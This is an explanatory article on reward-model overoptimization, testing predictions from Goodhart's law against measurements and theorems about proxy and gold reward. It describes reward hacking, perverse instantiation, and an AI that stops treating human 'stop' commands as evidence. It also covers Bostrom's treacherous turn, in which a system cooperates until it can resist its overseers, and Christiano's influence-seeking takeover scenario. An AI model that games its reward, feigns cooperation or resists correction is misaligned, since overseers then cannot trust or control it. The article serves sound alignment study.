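# Measured reward-model overoptimization as a test of predictions from Goodhart's law

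## Reward models and how overoptimization is measured

Developers can train a language model using scores from a reward model, a second neural network that has learned to predict which of two responses a person would prefer. They use a reward model because asking people about every response during training would be far too slow. Higher scores go with better responses up to a point, but with further training the responses can get worse while the score keeps rising. This failure is called reward-model overoptimization. It can occur because the reward model's predictions are imperfect, so training that strongly optimizes the score also favors responses that the reward model mistakenly rates highly.

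Writers on AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems do what people want, predicted this kind of problem before anyone had measured it in language models. Their predictions are usually called Goodhart's law. Since 2020, researchers have measured the problem by tracking both the reward model's score and a better measure of quality during optimization.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to use monetary targets. Each bank chose the measure of the money supply that had most steadily tracked national income, and hence inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account reproduced on a central-banking blog as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. This led him to remark, at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference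 in Sydney in July 1975, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". He meant the line as a joke and based it on limited observation, without deeper analysis.

Most people know Goodhart's law in the wording of the anthropologist Strathern (1997): "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The sentence comes from *'Improving ratings'*, an article about audit in British universities. Machine-learning researchers tend to quote this version.

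Goodhart's wording is about a correlation that breaks under pressure, while Strathern's is about a measure that loses its value. Neither specifies how much pressure it takes, how quickly the damage comes, or whether the outcome people care about gets worse or merely stops improving. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, later split the law into kinds of failure with different causes.

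### From comparisons to a score

The training method at issue is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes its three basic steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimize the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

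Reward models are trained on comparisons, in which a judge sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey of the method's statistics, gives an example from a public dataset. Someone asks for the name of the South African president. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that such facts can change. The judge prefers the second. People find it much easier to make a choice like this than to write an ideal answer or rate one on an absolute scale.

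To get from choices to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50 percent probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the probability to 73 percent, 2 points to 88 percent and 3 points to 95 percent. Training adjusts the network until the formula assigns high probability to the choices that judges made. For each pair, the training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the judge's choice. The loss is 0.13 if the reward model scored the preferred response 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scored it 2 points lower. The network is usually a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number.

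The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every score would not change its predictions. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing by itself, and experimenters have to choose the zero point. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarize Reddit posts and set the average score of the human-written summaries to zero.

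Their reward models performed well on the task. Given a summary and a copy with the participants' roles swapped, the larger model scored the correct one higher about 97 percent of the time. But it also favored longer summaries. When a labeler had improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher in fewer than two thirds of cases, while other people preferred it in about three quarters. This kind of error does little harm when the reward model only grades ordinary summaries, but training that optimizes for the score can exploit it by making summaries longer.

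### Two ways of optimizing

The model being optimized is called the policy. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to each possible response. The simplest way to optimize it is best-of-n. The policy produces n responses to the same prompt, the reward model scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This doesn't change the policy's parameters, but it can compete with more elaborate methods. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that for WebGPT, a model that answers questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat a version trained with reinforcement learning.

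Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy responds to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. The usual algorithm in this literature is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. Over many small updates, the policy can come to produce responses that the initial policy would almost never have given, whereas best-of-n always picks from n responses produced by the initial policy.

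### KL divergence as the amount of optimization

To plot results against "how much optimization", researchers need a number for it, and most use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the initial policy π₀:

KL = the average, over responses y drawn from π, of log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as the optimized policy favors responses that the initial one rarely gave. OpenAI's post describes a special case in which the optimized policy draws from the initial one until a response falls inside a chosen set. The KL divergence is then minus the logarithm of the chance that a single draw lands in the set. Ten nats correspond to a set that the initial policy hits about once in 22,000 draws.

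For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement at all:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the formula, let u be the share of the initial policy's responses that score below a given response. For a single draw, u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance that all n draws fall below some level u is uⁿ, so the best of them has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. A single draw has density 1, so this is also the ratio of new to old probability. KL is the average logarithm of that ratio over best-of-n responses, which is log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so KL is log n − (n − 1)/n.

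| n | log n | (n − 1)/n | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.00 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 11.00 | 1.00 | 10.0 |

KL divergence grows very slowly with the number of samples in best-of-n. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 takes sixty times as much computation and adds about four nats. Reaching 20 nats would take about 1.3 billion responses per prompt. This is why OpenAI describes best-of-n as suitable only for small amounts of optimization, and why researchers use reinforcement learning for larger amounts.

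*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) later proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence, and that the two are nearly equal when the policy is unlikely to give the same response twice in n draws. The difference matters most for very short answers. With only two equally likely responses, for example, the true divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is.

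KL divergence works less well for comparing the two methods. Stiennon and colleagues found that, at the same average proxy reward, labelers judged best-of-n and PPO summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved farther from its starting point in KL. Some of the movement in reinforcement learning evidently does not increase reward, so a given KL distance is not equivalent between the two methods.

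The same quantity also serves as a brake. In reinforcement learning, developers commonly subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximizes

r(y) − β · log[π(y) / π₀(y)]

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for it. The penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of response, and it keeps responses close to those on which the reward model learned its scores. The paper on InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), names overoptimization as the reason for including one.

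The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the initial probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With β = 1, if one response scores 2 points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of about 7. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 55. A weak penalty (small β) therefore lets small differences in score, including mistaken ones, dominate what the policy produces, while a strong penalty keeps the policy near its starting point whether or not the scores are accurate.

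### Proxy reward, gold reward and the basic graph

The proxy reward is the score that the optimization increases, and it rises whether or not overoptimization occurs. Detecting overoptimization therefore requires a second measure, the gold reward, which the experimenter treats as the truth and does not use in the optimization.

The basic graph of overoptimization plots proxy and gold reward against the amount of optimization, usually measured as KL divergence or its square root. The proxy curve climbs throughout. The gold curve typically climbs with it at first, then falls behind, peaks and declines. Overoptimization in the strict sense begins at the peak. Between the point where the curves separate and the peak, the policy is still improving, but by less than the proxy reward suggests. Researchers often use the square root because proxy reward tends to rise roughly in proportion to it. In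 *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, Mroueh and Nitsure show that the gain in reward is at most proportional to the square root of KL divergence if very high rewards are at least about as rare under the initial policy as under a normal distribution.

Human judges are the obvious source of a gold reward, and Stiennon and colleagues used them for an early graph of this kind. But human judgments are expensive. Labelers spent thousands of hours producing that project's training data, which contained about 65,000 comparisons. People also disagree. Labelers matched the researchers' choices 77 percent of the time, and the researchers matched one another's 73 percent of the time, so an experimenter has to average over many judgments. If the true preference rate is near 50 percent, 2,500 comparisons estimate it with a standard error of one percentage point.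 At that precision, a study with ten reward models and twenty points on each curve would need half a million comparisons, nearly eight times what Stiennon and colleagues collected.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Gold labels then cost almost nothing, so experimenters can draw as many curves as their computing budget allows. But the gold model is trained on human comparisons and makes errors, so a policy can score well on the gold reward and still disappoint people. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that human preferences can also fail to capture what people really care about, but sets that problem aside.

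### Two meanings of a sharp failure

Goodhart used the word "collapse", and many people who discuss his law assume that a proxy fails sharply under strong optimization. A sharp failure can be sudden, meaning that quality holds up and then drops within a narrow range of further optimization. It can also be extreme, meaning that quality ends up very low, perhaps far below where it was before any optimization. On the graph, a sudden failure appears as a steep fall in the gold curve after its peak, and an extreme failure appears as a fall to a very low point.

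Sudden failure and severe failure can each occur without the other. Suppose the initial policy's gold reward is 0 and it peaks at 1.0 after 6 nats. If it drops to 0.8 within the next tenth of a nat and stays there, the failure is sudden but mild, and the policy is still much better than it was at the start. If it instead loses 0.1 with each further nat, the decline is gradual, but the whole gain is gone by 16 nats, and the reward will keep falling without limit if the trend continues.

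How sudden a decline looks also depends on whether it is plotted against KL divergence or training steps. Gao and colleagues found that in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At that rate, if a policy takes a given number of steps to go from 0 to 10 nats, the same number of further steps will take it to 40. A decline that looks gradual in nats can therefore happen quickly in training.

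Extremity is harder to observe because a curve covers only the range that was tested. Following the hypothetical slow decline to a KL divergence of 16 nats with best-of-n sampling would take about 24 million responses per prompt.

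## What was predicted before the measurements

Between 2014 and 2019, before anyone had plotted proxy and gold reward for a language model, several writers tried to work out why and how optimizing an imperfect measure would go wrong. Most of them had in mind AI systems far more capable than the models researchers later tested. They disagreed about how the failure would unfold, with some describing a sudden break and one of the best-known accounts describing a slow drift.

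### The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's curse

One idea behind the predictions is older and comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose between uncertain options. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) considers someone who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if the estimates are right on average, the chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen when its estimate is too high.

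Ben-Haim (2020), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a simple case in which three options are all worth exactly zero. The option with the highest estimate is still worth zero, but if the errors are independent and normally distributed, its estimate averages 0.85 standard deviations above zero. With 30 options the gap is about two standard deviations, according to *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. It grows slowly, to 3.2 with a thousand options and 4.9 with a million.

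The chooser in this case is disappointed but no worse off, since every option had the same value. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an example in which the chooser does end up worse off. Five actions are each worth $10, and an agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of $2. Five other actions each lose $20, and the estimates of these have a standard deviation of $100. If the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, it will pick a bad one about 90 percent of the time. On average, the highest estimate is a gain of about $99, but the chosen action loses about $17. Picking at random would lose $5 on average.

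The result depends on how many options the agent compares. With one action of each kind, it picks the bad one 38 percent of the time and loses about $1.50 on average, which is better than picking at random. With two of each kind it loses about $8, and with ten of each kind nearly $20. As the search widens, the true value first rises and then falls, while the winning estimate keeps climbing. This is the same pattern as in the basic graph of overoptimization, and it requires only random errors that are larger for the worse actions. The average loss cannot exceed $20, because no action in the example is worse than −$20.

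Yudkowsky combined the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's curse. Suppose programmers give a powerful AI a formula for scoring outcomes, intending it to match human values. An AI that searches for very high scores will tend to find outcomes that the formula overrates, even if it isn't looking for loopholes. A more powerful AI searches more possibilities, so Yudkowsky expected it to find smaller flaws in the formula and do more damage with them.

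Smith and Winkler had proposed a remedy for the original curse, using Bayesian statistics to pull each estimate toward the value of a typical option, and pulling noisier estimates further. The ten actions in Yudkowsky's example have an average value of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. An agent given these figures and the noise level of each estimate would cut an estimate of $99 for a noisy action to about −$3 and leave an estimate of $12 for a safe action almost unchanged. A noisy action would then need an estimate of about $750 to be chosen.

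Yudkowsky objected that the remedy is only as good as its inputs. If the agent wrongly believes that its estimate for one of the bad actions has a standard deviation of $2, the correction will barely change that estimate, and a wide search will tend to find such mistakes. He thought the same problem would affect an AI designed to be unsure about what people value. In his example, programmers define human values in terms of facts about human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats people's protests as evidence and acts cautiously. Later it scans a brain and finds that, by the programmers' definition, what people want most is heroin. Now that it's sure, it no longer treats a shout of "stop" as evidence. The definition was wrong from the start, but the AI's behavior looked fine until it had learned enough to act on the mistake.

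Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody had yet convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse, and he discussed a case in which it does little harm. Suppose the proxy and the true value are positively correlated and jointly follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.5, options 4 standard deviations above average on the proxy are on average 2 above average in true value, and options 6 above on the proxy are on average 3 above in true value. The proxy overstates the gain, but choosing the option with the highest proxy score is still the best strategy, because average true value keeps rising with the proxy.

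He also noticed an asymmetry that he couldn't fully explain. An AI that maximized smiles might fill the world with microscopic smiley faces without creating any happiness, but an AI that maximized human happiness would produce more smiles than usual. He thought this asymmetry was a clue to the missing conditions.

### Perverse instantiation and neglected variables

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term perverse instantiation for a more dramatic form of the failure, in which an AI that greatly exceeds human abilities satisfies the wording of its goal but defeats the goal's purpose. If the goal is "Make us smile", the system might "Paralyze human facial musculatures into constant beaming smiles." People who hear the goal think of jokes because human habits of thought filter out alternatives like this one. A commentary published by IEET, a technology-ethics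 institute, stresses that an AI may lack those filters. Later research, such as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), treated perverse instantiation as part of what people mean by Goodhart's law.

Of all these predictions, Bostrom's describes the largest loss. He reserved "malignant" for failures that involve human extinction. According to *Superintelligence 12*, a reading guide to the chapter, people get no second try after such a failure, and it can happen only once developers have built an extraordinarily competent agent. A weaker system with the same goal might only be able to tell jokes. If that's right, tests on weak systems could go well and still give little warning of malignant failures.

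Bostrom also described a sudden failure, the treacherous turn, in which a system with its own goals cooperates while people can still stop it, then turns on them once it is strong enough to resist. Because the timing depends on the balance of power between the system and its overseers, a graph of gold reward against KL divergence might show nothing unusual until the turn.

In *Of myths and moonshine*, a short contribution to Edge.org, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considered a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect. He observed that such a system will often "set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and that the result may be highly undesirable if people care about one of those variables. He compared this to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The mechanism Russell suggested requires neither hidden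 goals nor noise.

Suppose a delivery company's software scores schedules by speed and fuel use and ignores how much rest the drivers get. If every minute of rest slows deliveries a little, the schedule with the best score will contain no rest, even if the software measures speed and fuel use perfectly. Russell's mechanism therefore leads to an extreme outcome, but not necessarily a sudden one, since the software could remove the rest one minute at a time.

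Russell's remark depends on a trade-off, such as one between drivers' speed and their rest. If rested drivers were faster, optimizing for speed would protect their rest. Russell's words "often" and "may" allow for such cases. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by Neth, quotes the remark as the intuition behind a 2020 theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Russell expected the danger to grow with a system's ability. In the passage that AI Impacts reproduces in *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, he said the main concern was a system's capacity to make high-quality decisions, where "quality" means success by the objective that people gave it.

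### Reward hacking in ordinary machine learning

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) wanted to discuss accidents without relying on superintelligence, which they thought could lead to needlessly speculative arguments. One of their five problems was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward in a way its designer didn't intend. They already had real examples, including an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit that kept time but produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer.

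"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Goodhart's law as one of several causes of reward hacking and illustrates it with an office-cleaning robot. A designer notices that the robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then use more than it needs, or pour bleach down the drain. The paper also lists a cause closer to reward models, which is that a system can exploit a reward learned by a neural network if the network gives abnormally high scores along even one of the many dimensions of its input.

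Amodei and colleagues wrote that the problem might not occur in the simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could correct it without much harm. For example, if an advertising system gets caught in a feedback loop and keeps promoting whatever is already popular, its owner loses some revenue and replaces the system. Amodei and colleagues expected more trouble from agents that are more complex and act over longer periods. A complicated agent has more ways to get reward without doing its job, just as a complicated program has more bugs than a simple one. An agent that has found an easy source of reward also has no reason to stop using it.

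"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) described several possible fixes and the limitations of each. Developers could combine several reward functions, by averaging them or taking the lowest score, but some bad behaviors might score well on all of them. Capping the reward would remove the incentive for unlikely strategies with very high rewards, but it wouldn't stop a robot from closing its eyes to avoid seeing dirt. Training the reward function in advance and then fixing it, as basic RLHF does, would prevent the agent from influencing it. But a fixed reward function can't learn from what happens afterwards, which might create other vulnerabilities. John Schulman, one of the paper's authors, later co-authored the 2022 experiment that used a large reward model in place of human judges.

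### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

These writers used similar names for different mechanisms. Manheim and Garrabrant, building on an earlier discussion by Garrabrant, distinguished four kinds of failure, which can occur together.

**Regressional Goodhart** is a more general form of the optimizer's curse. The proxy equals the true goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for noise. For example, the student with the best mark in an exam was probably both able and lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental kind and write that "it cannot be avoided", since any inexact measure contains some noise.

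**Extremal Goodhart** occurs when optimization reaches cases unlike those in which people observed the link between proxy and goal. It has two versions, which would look different on a graph. In the first, someone has fitted too simple a model. Suppose the true value is x − 0.05x², but the observations only cover values of x from 0 to 1. The squared term is at most 0.05 in that range, so x looks like an excellent proxy. As optimization raises x, the true value peaks at 5 when x is 10, returns to zero at 20, and falls to −40 at 40. The final loss is large, but the curve has no break.

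In the second version, the relationship between the proxy and the true value changes at some boundary. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so the usual link between measured speed and storm damage no longer holds. The change can be abrupt. If the true value equals the proxy up to 10 and the proxy minus 5 above 10, a tiny step past 10 cuts the true value roughly in half. Extremal Goodhart therefore covers both gradual and sudden declines, and predicting it doesn't specify which will occur.

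**Causal Goodhart** occurs when acting on the proxy changes its relationship to the goal. For example, a planner may use an accurate model of wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind and make the model inaccurate.

**Adversarial Goodhart** requires an agent with goals of its own. The standard example is a possibly untrue story that the British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras. Some people bred cobras and killed them for the money, and the country ended up with more cobras than before. Bostrom's treacherous turn is another example. A language model can drift toward whatever its reward model overrates without having such goals, so a falling gold reward is not in itself evidence of adversarial Goodhart.

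Manheim and Garrabrant wrote that Goodhart effects matter more as more power goes into optimizing the proxy, and that AI therefore makes them especially important. They did not predict how large or abrupt the damage would be in a machine-learning system.

### Christiano's gradual scenario

Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, published the post *What failure looks like* on March 17, 2019. He wanted to correct the stereotype of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system takes its makers by surprise. The post describes two scenarios for what might happen if people fail to make AI systems that try to do what they want. He later wrote in discussion of the post that his median expectation was that people would succeed at this well enough to avoid catastrophe.

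The first scenario starts from a difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try many approaches and see which ones work. There is no such test for helping Bob decide whether he should, because it may take years to find out whether the vote led to the kind of society he wants. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between how well people can achieve the two kinds of goal.

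People would respond by building proxies for the things that are hard to measure, and for a while this would work. Profit, for example, would at first reflect the value companies deliver to consumers, but more and more of it would come from manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. People would notice such problems, improve the proxies and add restrictions, until the system became too complicated for them to correct without AI. Those corrections would then also depend on trial and error and measurable targets.

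Christiano thought there might never be a moment when most people agreed that things had gone wrong. People really would get richer for a time, and intellectuals would have reasonable arguments about whether the results were good or bad. He called this "going out with a whimper". The loss would build up slowly but end up very large, because people would no longer have any real influence over where society was going.

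The drift may not go so far, because early failures are often obvious. A traffic system rewarded for reducing jams might send cars around in circles, because a moving car doesn't count as stuck. Drivers would complain and the city would change the reward. The system would have to go through many such corrections before it found a trick that nobody noticed. This argument is good as long as people can understand what the system is doing. Christiano's scenario becomes a concern when they can't, so the disagreement is largely about whether human oversight can keep up with the systems.

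The second scenario includes a sudden break. Training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake and perform well because doing so gains them more influence. They would behave usefully until some shock, such as a war or a cyberattack, set off a series of failures that people could not recover from. Christiano called this "going out with a bang". He also expected that if AI progress were fast enough, events would look more like the stereotype of an AI takeover. His gradual scenario would be slower than such a takeover, but it would not necessarily take a long time.

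### Six claims that experiments can test

Together these texts contain six claims that experiments can test separately. None of the claims includes a number, such as the amount of optimization at which the true value should peak, so the tests concern the direction and shape of the curves.

| Claim | Who made it, and how explicitly | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy overstates the true value | Smith and Winkler, Yudkowsky, and Manheim and Garrabrant, all explicitly | On a common scale, gold reward keeps pace with proxy reward under strong optimization |
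| The true value eventually falls | Bostrom explicitly, for superintelligence; Christiano explicitly, over the long run; Russell as a possibility | Gold reward keeps rising, or levels off, as far as anyone optimizes |
| Stronger optimizers make it worse | Yudkowsky and Manheim and Garrabrant explicitly; Amodei and colleagues as an expectation about more complex agents | More optimization, or a more capable policy, brings no greater loss |
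| The change is sudden | Bostrom explicitly, in the treacherous turn; Christiano explicitly in the second scenario, but not in the first; Yudkowsky by implication | Closely spaced measurements show a smooth decline |
| The loss is extreme | Bostrom explicitly; Christiano explicitly, in both scenarios; Russell as a possibility | Gold reward stays near or above its starting value under the strongest optimization tried |
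| Repairs are themselves exploited | Yudkowsky explicitly; Christiano explicitly; Amodei and colleagues as a risk with particular repairs | A repair still works after a policy has been optimized hard against it |

The claim about stronger optimizers can be tested in two ways. A researcher can optimize one policy for longer, which moves it further along its curve, or optimize a more capable policy against the same reward model, which produces a new curve. Yudkowsky argued that a more powerful AI searches a larger space, which could apply to either. But if a small model lost much of its gold reward with further training, and a larger model trained against the same reward model lost no more than the small one, the claim would be right about the amount of optimization and wrong about capability.

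## Mathematical models of optimizing an imperfect proxy

Researchers have since turned parts of these predictions into theorems. In some of their models, the true value keeps rising as an optimizer increases the proxy. In others, it levels off, falls back to where it started, or ends far below that. If the proxy is simply inaccurate, the result depends on how common very large errors are and whether they are more common for bad responses. If the proxy leaves out something people care about, the result depends on how much of it can be lost.

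### Independent noise

The simplest model treats the proxy reward as the true value X plus noise Z that is independent of X. Suppose both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Gao and colleagues show that responses with a proxy reward of p then have an average true value of

p · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var stands for the variance, the square of the standard deviation. This is regressional Goodhart written as a formula. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half, so a response with a proxy reward of 4 is worth 2 on average and owes the other 2 to luck.

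With standard deviations of 1 for both X and Z, the best of 1,000 responses has a proxy reward of about 4.6 and a true value of about 2.3. The best of a million has a proxy reward of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. Selecting with a perfect measure would have given true values of 3.2 and 4.9, so the noise reduces the possible gain by 29 percent in both cases. The policy still improves with every increase in n, as in the jointly normal case that Yudkowsky discussed.

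More noise makes expected true value rise more slowly with proxy reward, but can't make it fall. If the noise has nine times the variance of the true value, each extra point of proxy reward still adds a tenth of a point of expected true value. Gao and colleagues prove nearly the same result for noise that isn't normal but stays within a narrow range. Noise of this kind can therefore explain why gold reward lags behind proxy reward, but not why it would fall. Gao and colleagues did see it fall, and concluded that either the noise didn't meet these assumptions or some other Goodhart effect was at work. They expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause.

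### When large errors are common

Normal noise does limited damage because very large errors are rare. Of the normal errors that exceed 4 standard deviations, fewer than 1 percent exceed 5. If the probability of an error larger than x instead shrinks only as 1/x³, about half of the errors above 4 also exceed 5, and 97 percent of those above 100 also exceed 101. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than under any exponential distribution. With heavy-tailed errors, a response with an enormous proxy reward most likely got it from one enormous error, and its quality had little effect on the reward.

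*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which further optimization of the proxy is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. In the strong form, proxy and true value are negatively correlated among the options with the highest proxy scores.

In their simplest example of the weak form, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and errors follow an exponential distribution. Once the required proxy score is above 1, raising it further cuts every option's chance of passing by the same factor. The average true value of the options that pass therefore levels off, at 0.90 if the average error is 0.1. If the average error is 1, it levels off at 0.58, only slightly above the 0.50 expected from a random pick.

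If the true values stay the same but the error is heavy-tailed, the average true value rises and then falls. The table shows a case in which the error is always at least 0.1 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.1/x)³. The proxy looks excellent at first because its correlation with the true value is 0.96.

| Options kept, by proxy score | KL in nats | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0.50 |
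| Top 30 percent | 1.2 | 0.84 |
| Top 8 percent | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Top 1 in 2,700 | 7.9 | 0.67 |
| Top 1 in 1.15 million | 14.0 | 0.52 |

An option worth 1 is 1,331 times as likely to pass as an option worth 0 when the required score is 1.1, but only 1.33 times as likely when the required score is 11, because both options then need a large error.

The decline in this example is gradual, taking more than 11 nats, and the average never drops below 0.50. This floor exists whenever the error is independent of the true value, because a better option is then at least as likely as a worse one to reach a required score. Selection may therefore bring no improvement, but on average it can't do worse than a random pick.

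El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for errors with thicker tails than a normal distribution. If the correlation between proxy and goal is ρ, keeping a smaller share of the options than √(1/ρ² − 1) may be counterproductive. That limit is about 49 percent for a correlation of 0.9 and 14 percent for 0.99. Selecting only the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995.

The rule is rough and can stop selection too early. In the example above, it would stop at the top 30 percent, although the true value keeps rising until about the top 8 percent. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's own cases, where true values also have a heavy tail, it would stop at 1 in 256, but the harm begins only at about 1 in 4 million. If the true values have a heavier tail than the errors, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter. When errors are normally distributed, selection can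 also go much further than the rule allows. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that in this case a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative down to about the top 1 in 50 billion.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the KL penalty can't guarantee protection from reward-model errors if the initial policy's proxy rewards have a heavy tail. For any average proxy reward, however high, and any KL divergence, however small, some policy reaches that reward within that divergence.

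Such a policy behaves almost like the initial one but occasionally gives a response with a very high reward. Suppose the initial policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy that exceeds 1,000 once in every 100 responses gains about 15 points of average reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the initial policy. A policy that exceeds a million once in every 100,000 responses gains the same 15 points with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. The divergence would be smaller still if the high-reward responses were even rarer and more extreme.

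The new policy's average true value barely changes, provided that true value has a light tail, because nearly all the policy's responses are the same as before. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. The name may mislead, because the policy ends up about as good as it was before training. By contrast, they also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, the true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

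The heavy-tail theorem proves that these policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence will more likely grow together under a fixed penalty, which leaves room for real improvement. They worry more about training that holds KL divergence at a target. A policy at that target can still raise its average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it may lower the quality of its ordinary responses to do so. A bounded reward would prevent catastrophic Goodhart but could introduce a new error. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

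Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models for heavy tails, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. Both scored 30,000 strings of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Starling also scored 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model. The OpenAssistant model's scores on random strings looked roughly normal, and so did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama texts are the more relevant test because developers start from a policy that writes sensibly.

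Random samples rarely reach the far end of a distribution, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model. A policy that produced this string 1 percent of the time would diverge from the chat model by more than 13 nats and gain only about 0.02 points of average reward, whereas the exploits in the theorem gain a lot of reward with little divergence. But the search covered only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings, and the tail of the reward is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error.

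### Errors that depend on the true value

These measurements are hard to reconcile with the fall in gold reward that Gao and colleagues saw, because optimization should never lower the true value if the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent, since responses that a reward model greatly overrates may have features that people dislike. They also say that a better search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's models might have heavier tails than the two they tested.

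Optimizing a proxy can fail badly when its errors depend on the true value, even if the errors average zero at every level of true value and have no heavy tails. In one example from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, the true value follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The reward model scores responses perfectly if their true value is more than 1 standard deviation from average, and makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 on all others. As an optimizer selects for higher and higher proxy reward, the average true value goes to zero.

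To earn a proxy reward of 10, an excellent response, which the reward model scores without error, would have to be 10 standard deviations above average. A mediocre response would need an error of about 5 standard deviations, which is far more common. If the reward model were equally error-prone on every response, the true value would rise by 0.2 for each point of proxy reward. Removing the errors on the best responses therefore makes strong optimization less useful.

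Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, studied dependent errors more systematically. They first let true value and error follow a joint normal distribution, in which the error can be correlated with the true value. The average true value then rises in proportion to the proxy, with a slope of

(Var(X) + Cov(X, Z)) / (Var(X) + Var(Z) + 2·Cov(X, Z))

where Cov is the covariance. With a true-value variance of 1 and an error variance of 0.5, the slope is 0.67 if the covariance is zero, 0.62 if it is 0.3 and 0.78 if it is −0.3. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the true value varies more than the error, which guarantees a positive slope. Without that assumption the slope could be negative, but then the proxy would have been negatively correlated with the true value from the start. In neither case does the curve rise and later turn down.

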